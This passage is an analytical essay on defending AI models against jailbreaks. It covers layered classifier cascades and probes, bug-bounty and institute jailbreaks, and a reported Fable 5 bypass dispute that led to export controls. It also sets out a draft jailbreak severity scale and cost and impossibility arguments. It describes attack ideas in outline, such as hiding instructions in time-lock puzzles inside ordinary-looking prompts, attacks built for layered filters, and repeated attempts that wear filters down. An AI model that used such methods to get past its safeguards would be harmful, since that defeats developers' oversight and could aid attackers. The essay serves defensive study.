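The other improvements are less certain. At the old system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but would produce one or none by chance about 12% of the time. Anthropic compares the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but when it re-ran the older design, the refusal rate was only 0.073%. Two of the lower-compute system's predecessors refused less often than it does.

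Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade or the final system. However, according to a footnote, experts outside the programme found some for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The AI Security Institute announced its own universal jailbreaks of Constitutional Classifiers the following month.

### What layers cost

If either of two filters can block a request, an attack has to get past both, but their false alarms add up. Two filters that each wrongly block 0.1% of harmless requests could together block up to 0.2%. If both must agree to block a request, as in a simple cascade, false alarms fall, but every attack the first filter misses gets through. A first filter that catches 99% of attacks, followed by a second that confirms 95% of those, stops only 94% of attacks.

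Anthropic's first stage, a probe, is deliberately oversensitive for this reason. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, but the system refuses only 0.05%, so roughly 99 of every 100 exchanges the probe flags are eventually cleared. The layers also need to make different mistakes. On a collection of jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with an outside classifier's scores than two outside classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe and classifier together also performed better than either alone.

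An attacker who knows about the layers can still plan for them. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built an open pipeline that stopped every standard attack on a set of especially harmful requests. An attack designed for layered filters succeeded on 71% of those requests.

### Keeping the screening separate from the answering

A separate filter is unaffected when an attacker gets the model to comply, a point Anthropic relied on when it answered Pliny's claims about Fable 5. A developer can also retrain the filter without changing the model. But a filter has to use much less compute than the model it guards, so it will usually be worse at interpreting text.

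Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) formalize this drawback in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They prove that if time-lock puzzles are secure, there are models that no fast prompt filter can protect. A time-lock puzzle is a cryptographic tool that hides a message quickly but takes a set amount of computation to open. An attacker can hide a harmful instruction in such a puzzle, then encode the puzzle in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. A model that runs for long enough can open the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a much faster filter can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. A related theorem covers output filters.

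Ball and colleagues prove that some models are impossible to filter from the outside. The model they construct has to solve the puzzle and obey what it finds, which they admit may be contrived behavior. They don't show that Claude or GPT does this, so their broader conclusion, that external filters can't make a model safe, is unproven for the models people use.

The theorem does identify a real weakness, though, and Anthropic's probe partly avoids it. The probe reads the results of the model's own computation, so it doesn't have to predict how the model will interpret a prompt, as a weaker, separate filter would. But this also makes the probe less independent of the model. The developer has to fit a new probe to each model, and anything that disturbs the model's internal representations may also disturb the probe.

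### The Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to approved organisations. Sensitive requests to Fable 5 went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that this affected under 5% of sessions. It also reported that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but that UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic said it probably couldn't prevent universal jailbreaks altogether, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

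Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive Andy Jassy told the US Treasury Secretary he was worried about jailbreaks of the two models. On June 12, the Commerce Secretary imposed export controls on both. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the controls covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons inside it. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

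The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known software vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. It objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would stop every leading developer from releasing new models.

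David Sacks, a presidential adviser, gave the administration's account the next day. He said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks considered any way through the barrier between the public and Mythos's hacking abilities inherently serious. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue.

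The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added to the first statement, reporting that in one case the Amazon researchers had obtained code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. When Anthropic tried to reproduce the results with other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

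This is good evidence that the Amazon researchers obtained nothing dangerous. It is weaker evidence that the bypass is harmless, because the same method might yield something more harmful in another test. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, and that government testers consider both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the officials who called the bypass serious haven't published evidence that it led to anything worse.

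Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Even if just under 1% of attempts got through, an attacker could succeed by trying repeatedly, although Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure also covers only one technique, and the self-check discussed earlier had a similar figure across many attacks before a different one broke it. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

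### Grading a jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since published a draft scale for cybersecurity, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four axes:

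- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth** is how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The scores on the four axes are added together. That makes sense if each axis is roughly logarithmic, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities behind them. A jailbreak that gives twice the advantage on twice as many tasks would then count as four times as bad. With addition alone, a jailbreak that offers no new capability could still score highly for being easy and well known, so the draft gives any jailbreak with zero capability gain a CJS-0. Assessors can raise the final level above the calculated one but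 can't lower it.

On the scale, a jailbreak that took hundreds of thousands of queries to find but then worked on the first try would score low for discoverability and high for ease of weaponization. If someone published it, its discoverability score would immediately jump. A jailbreak's level can also fall with time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious software vulnerability. A jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been serious, but today every scanner detects the vulnerability, so the capability gain is zero.

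Going by Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, that bypass would presumably also be a CJS-0. A common scale wouldn't have settled the argument, because the government could have disputed the capability score. But with one, both sides could at least have seen that they disagreed about capability gain, which they could test.

The scale also helps readers interpret later safety reports. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak, which leaves open the possibility of less severe ones. Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more readily than those of Opus 5. The practice of handing risky requests to a weaker model has also spread. When *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested Opus 5.5, requests that triggered the cyber filter went to Opus 5.

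OpenAI has focused more on the model's own refusals. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra is also more robust over longer interactions. These figures can't be compared with Anthropic's because the requests and attacks differ.

### The argument that no useful filter can win

Anthropic's claim that perfect resistance is probably impossible has a general argument behind it:

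1. Some harmful requests look just like legitimate ones.
2. Blocking everything that might be harmful would cost legitimate users too much.
3. Attempts are cheap, so an attacker can keep making them.

If the first two claims are true, any useful filter lets some harmful requests through. Even a tiny chance of success per attempt becomes a near certainty over enough attempts, so no useful filter can stop an unlimited search.

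In much of cybersecurity, harmful requests resemble legitimate ones. Testing a company's defences involves the same work as breaking into them, and the difference is who does it and with whose permission. People also find ambiguous requests hard to judge. In a user study by Xu and colleagues, 66% of answers about an ambiguous request related to bomb-making favoured refusing, compared with 14% for one related to fraud. Other cybersecurity activities are much less ambiguous. Anthropic's classifiers aim to block all help with ransomware and with sabotaging power or water systems, because these activities are far more useful to attackers than to defenders.

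A developer can also use information other than the text of a request. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) found that probes could detect risky topics but, at thresholds carried over from other data, blocked most harmless requests on the same topics. It suggests using verified facts such as a person's role and authorisation. Mythos 5 already works somewhat like this, since only approved organisations can use it. But credentials can leak. In April 2026, outsiders used information from a data breach to access an earlier restricted Mythos model.

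**The cost of blocking.** How much caution is reasonable depends on the stakes. Suppose a missed harmful request does damage H and a wrongly blocked harmless one does damage C. If a request has probability h of being harmful, blocking it is the better choice when

h > C / (C + H).

If H is 1,000 times C, a developer should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful, even though about 999 of every 1,000 requests at that threshold are harmless. This reasoning explains both Fable 5's safety margin and the use of a weaker model, Opus 4.8, to answer blocked requests. An answer from Opus 4.8 is much better than no answer, so C falls and the developer can be stricter. Anthropic found that Fable 5 with its classifiers on performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, so the arrangement limits what an attacker can get without a bypass.

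Cautious filters also hinder legitimate users. At launch, Fable 5 sent most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model, which was a loss for scientists. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, argue that broad bans on topics hold back legitimate defenders. They propose judging each request by its technical content, weighing what it offers an attacker against its defensive benefit and how often legitimate users ask for it. Blocking can also make people less safe, because a security team that can't get help finding a flaw may leave it open for an attacker.

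The AI Security Institute's search of Constitutional Classifiers cost only about $330, partly because its accounts were exempt from bans. Suppose that an ordinary account costs $20 to replace and is banned after 20 flags. If the filter flags 1% of the institute's 660,000 queries, the attacker loses 330 accounts and pays about $6,900 in total. If it flags half of them, the attacker loses 16,500 accounts and pays more than $330,000. A bill of $6,900 wouldn't deter a criminal gang, but $330,000 would deter most gangs, though not a government.

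The argument assumes that each attempt's chance of success stays the same, but a developer who notices an attack can retrain the filter, forcing the attacker to start again. Anthropic had its new classifier ready less than three weeks after the Amazon report led to the export controls.

The argument also has a gap, because it shows only that a useful filter must let through some harmful requests, not that these include the one a given attacker needs. If the ambiguous requests are all fairly mild, a filter could pass them and still stop every request for the most dangerous help. For the conclusion to hold in full, attackers must also be able to disguise dangerous requests as ambiguous ones without losing the content. The evidence on implicit patterns suggests that they often can, but how often this works for the most dangerous requests has to be tested.

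Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a version of the conclusion without any assumptions about attackers. Some rules are undecidable, meaning no program can correctly judge every case. One example is a ban on all programs that would eventually do a certain thing when run. Suppose a model can produce any finite text and a filter enforces such a rule perfectly. A program could then judge any text by searching for a prompt and random choices that make the model produce it, and checking whether the filter blocks it. Since no program can judge every case, the filter can't be perfect. It must be wrong about infinitely many texts.

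The proof is sound, but it has little practical consequence. A real product limits the length of its replies, so the number of possible replies is finite, and a perfect filter exists at least in principle. The theorem also concerns how many mistakes a filter makes, not how often they come up, so a filter could be wrong about infinitely many texts that nobody will ever write.

### Perfect guardrails or expensive attacks

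During the June dispute, Axios reported that one option was for Anthropic to make its models impossible to jailbreak, but noted that this might not be achievable. Sacks described a narrower request. He wanted Anthropic to fix one known bypass or withdraw the model. The government accepted an imperfect fix, lifting the controls after Anthropic had reduced that bypass to under 1%.

The case for demanding more from a filter is that even a low success rate may be unacceptable if one success could lead to mass deaths. Making attacks more expensive works against people who give up when the expense grows, but it does little against a well-funded intelligence service. A universal jailbreak also lets an attacker spread the expense over many questions.

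Requiring a filter to withstand every search is an impossible standard that in practice keeps the model from the public. For some capabilities that may be right, and restricting Mythos 5 to approved organisations is a decision of this kind. When a capability is already available elsewhere, as Anthropic says was true of everything in the Amazon report, withdrawing the model hurts users a lot while barely hindering attackers. Making attacks harder is the better aim in that case, as long as the developer also watches for successful attacks and repairs the filter quickly.

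Amer and colleagues recommend that rules specify a tolerable error rate for a stated kind of use and attacker. A regulator could, for example, require a filter to resist a team of experts with a fixed budget for at least a certain number of hours before they find a universal jailbreak. The rule should also cap the share of harmless requests that the filter may block, since otherwise the easiest way to comply would be to refuse nearly everything.
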